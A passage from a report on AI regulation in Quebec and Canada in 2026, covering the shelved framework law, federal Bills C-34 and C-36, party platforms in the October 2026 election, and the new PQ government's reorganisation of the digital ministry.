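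The government's priorities may explain more. Arbour and colleagues list an April 2026 law that merged or abolished several public bodies, and a June 2026 law meant mainly to reduce regulatory and administrative burdens. A government with that agenda had little reason to create a regulator and impose new duties on companies. But neither law concerned AI, and neither proves that the government rejected RP-1 for this reason.

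The Conseil's later history is hard to trace. The library does not list it among the bodies that the April law merged or abolished, but it may no longer be active.

### Ottawa's change of course

After Bill C-27 failed in 2025, Quebec no longer risked duplicating a federal AI act. The Quebec government still did not present an AI bill of its own, which suggests that overlap was not the main obstacle.

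The federal government has not replaced the act. It published a national AI strategy on 4 June 2026. *Une structure sans cadre réglementaire* (2026), an analysis by Miller Thomson lawyers in Droit-inc, reports that Ottawa plans no comprehensive AI law and is unlikely to revive the old proposal. It describes the strategy as closer to the American approach, with sector standards and targeted measures for high-risk areas, than to the European Union's general law. Since the Conseil borrowed its four risk levels from the EU, its proposed law would stand out more in Canada now than in 2024.

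Some witnesses before a House of Commons committee have defended a slower approach, according to two transcripts from Publications du gouvernement du Canada. One called C-27 a rushed response to pressure to act on AI and said it had largely copied the EU's approach. Another wanted lawmakers to evaluate existing law and find its gaps before introducing new AI bills, and cited Quebec's rules on automated decisions as evidence that laws already apply to AI. Measure 7.1 follows much the same logic. The Conseil's experts had also examined Quebec's existing law, but they concluded that Quebec needed a framework law.

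Ottawa has turned to narrower bills. Bill C-34, tabled on 10 June 2026, would require companies that offer AI chatbots to act responsibly. It includes measures against harmful content and protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. In L'Écho de Laval's *Un premier pas positif du gouvernement fédéral vers la réglementation de l'IA* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada said the bill's effectiveness would depend heavily on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor in British Columbia, thought Ottawa needed to go further. On 15 June the government tabled Bill C-36, a reform of federal privacy law for businesses that would allow large fines, Droit-inc reports.

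If Parliament passes Bill C-34, chatbot companies will have duties that Quebec's ministerial orders cannot impose. Within Quebec, Law 25 is still the closest thing to a binding AI rule for private businesses in general.

### The 2026 election and the new government

The parties offered different plans for AI in the October 2026 election. *Élection québécoise 2026* (2026), a comparison by the Quebec cybersecurity group Hackfest, summarises them.

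| Party | Commitment on AI |
|---|---|
| Parti Québécois (PQ) | A regulatory framework for the public and private sectors |
| Quebec Liberal Party | Flexible rules for the public and private sectors, based on transparency |
| Québec solidaire | A framework based on transparency, privacy and copyright |
| Conservative Party of Quebec | Ethical governance of AI in the state only |
| Coalition avenir Québec (CAQ), Legault and Fréchette's party | Faster use of AI in the state |

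Only the PQ and the Liberals explicitly promised rules for both sectors, the scope the Conseil wanted. The CAQ's promise matches its record in office, when it wrote rules for the administration and encouraged it to use more AI. Hackfest also found that none of the parties had committed to testing AI systems for bias or effects on privacy.

On 24 August 2026, the CAQ, the Liberals, the PQ and Québec solidaire endorsed a code for the responsible use of AI in politics. According to IVADO (2026), the code commits them not to use AI to mislead voters. IVADO wrote it with CEIMIA, and people from both organisations had co-led themes in the Conseil's consultation. Unlike a law, the code depends on the parties' willingness to sign it and keep to it.

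The PQ won power, and on 21 October Premier Paul St-Pierre Plamondon appointed Anne Nguyen, a newly elected member, as minister delegate for AI and digital affairs (CIME, *Anne Nguyen hérite de 2 ministères*, 2026). In an interview described in Binette's *L'IA pour faciliter la vie des citoyens* (2026), Nguyen stressed the need for rigorous oversight of AI. But her main example concerned improving public services rather than regulating companies. She cited Finland, where people can file a tax return in a few clicks because the state reuses data it already has. She had not yet received her mandate letter.

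The new government then began to dismantle the MCN, the ministry behind all the measures since 2024. *Le PQ démantèle le ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (Boudreau, 2026) describes this as part of a wider reorganisation. The MCN dated from 2022 and had more than 2,000 employees. According to 95.7 KYK's *Le Québec envoie-t-il un signal de vulnérabilité aux pirates du monde entier ?* (2026), they and Nguyen now answer to Alain Therrien, the president of the Treasury Board. Gilles Bélanger, a former digital minister, criticised the decision and believes it is meant to cut jobs.

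Therrien's office said the changes were already in effect but would require an amendment to the law. The reorganisation should not by itself cancel the 2025 statement of principles, which is based on a separate statute. But the Integration Strategy runs only to 2026, and it is unclear what will replace it.
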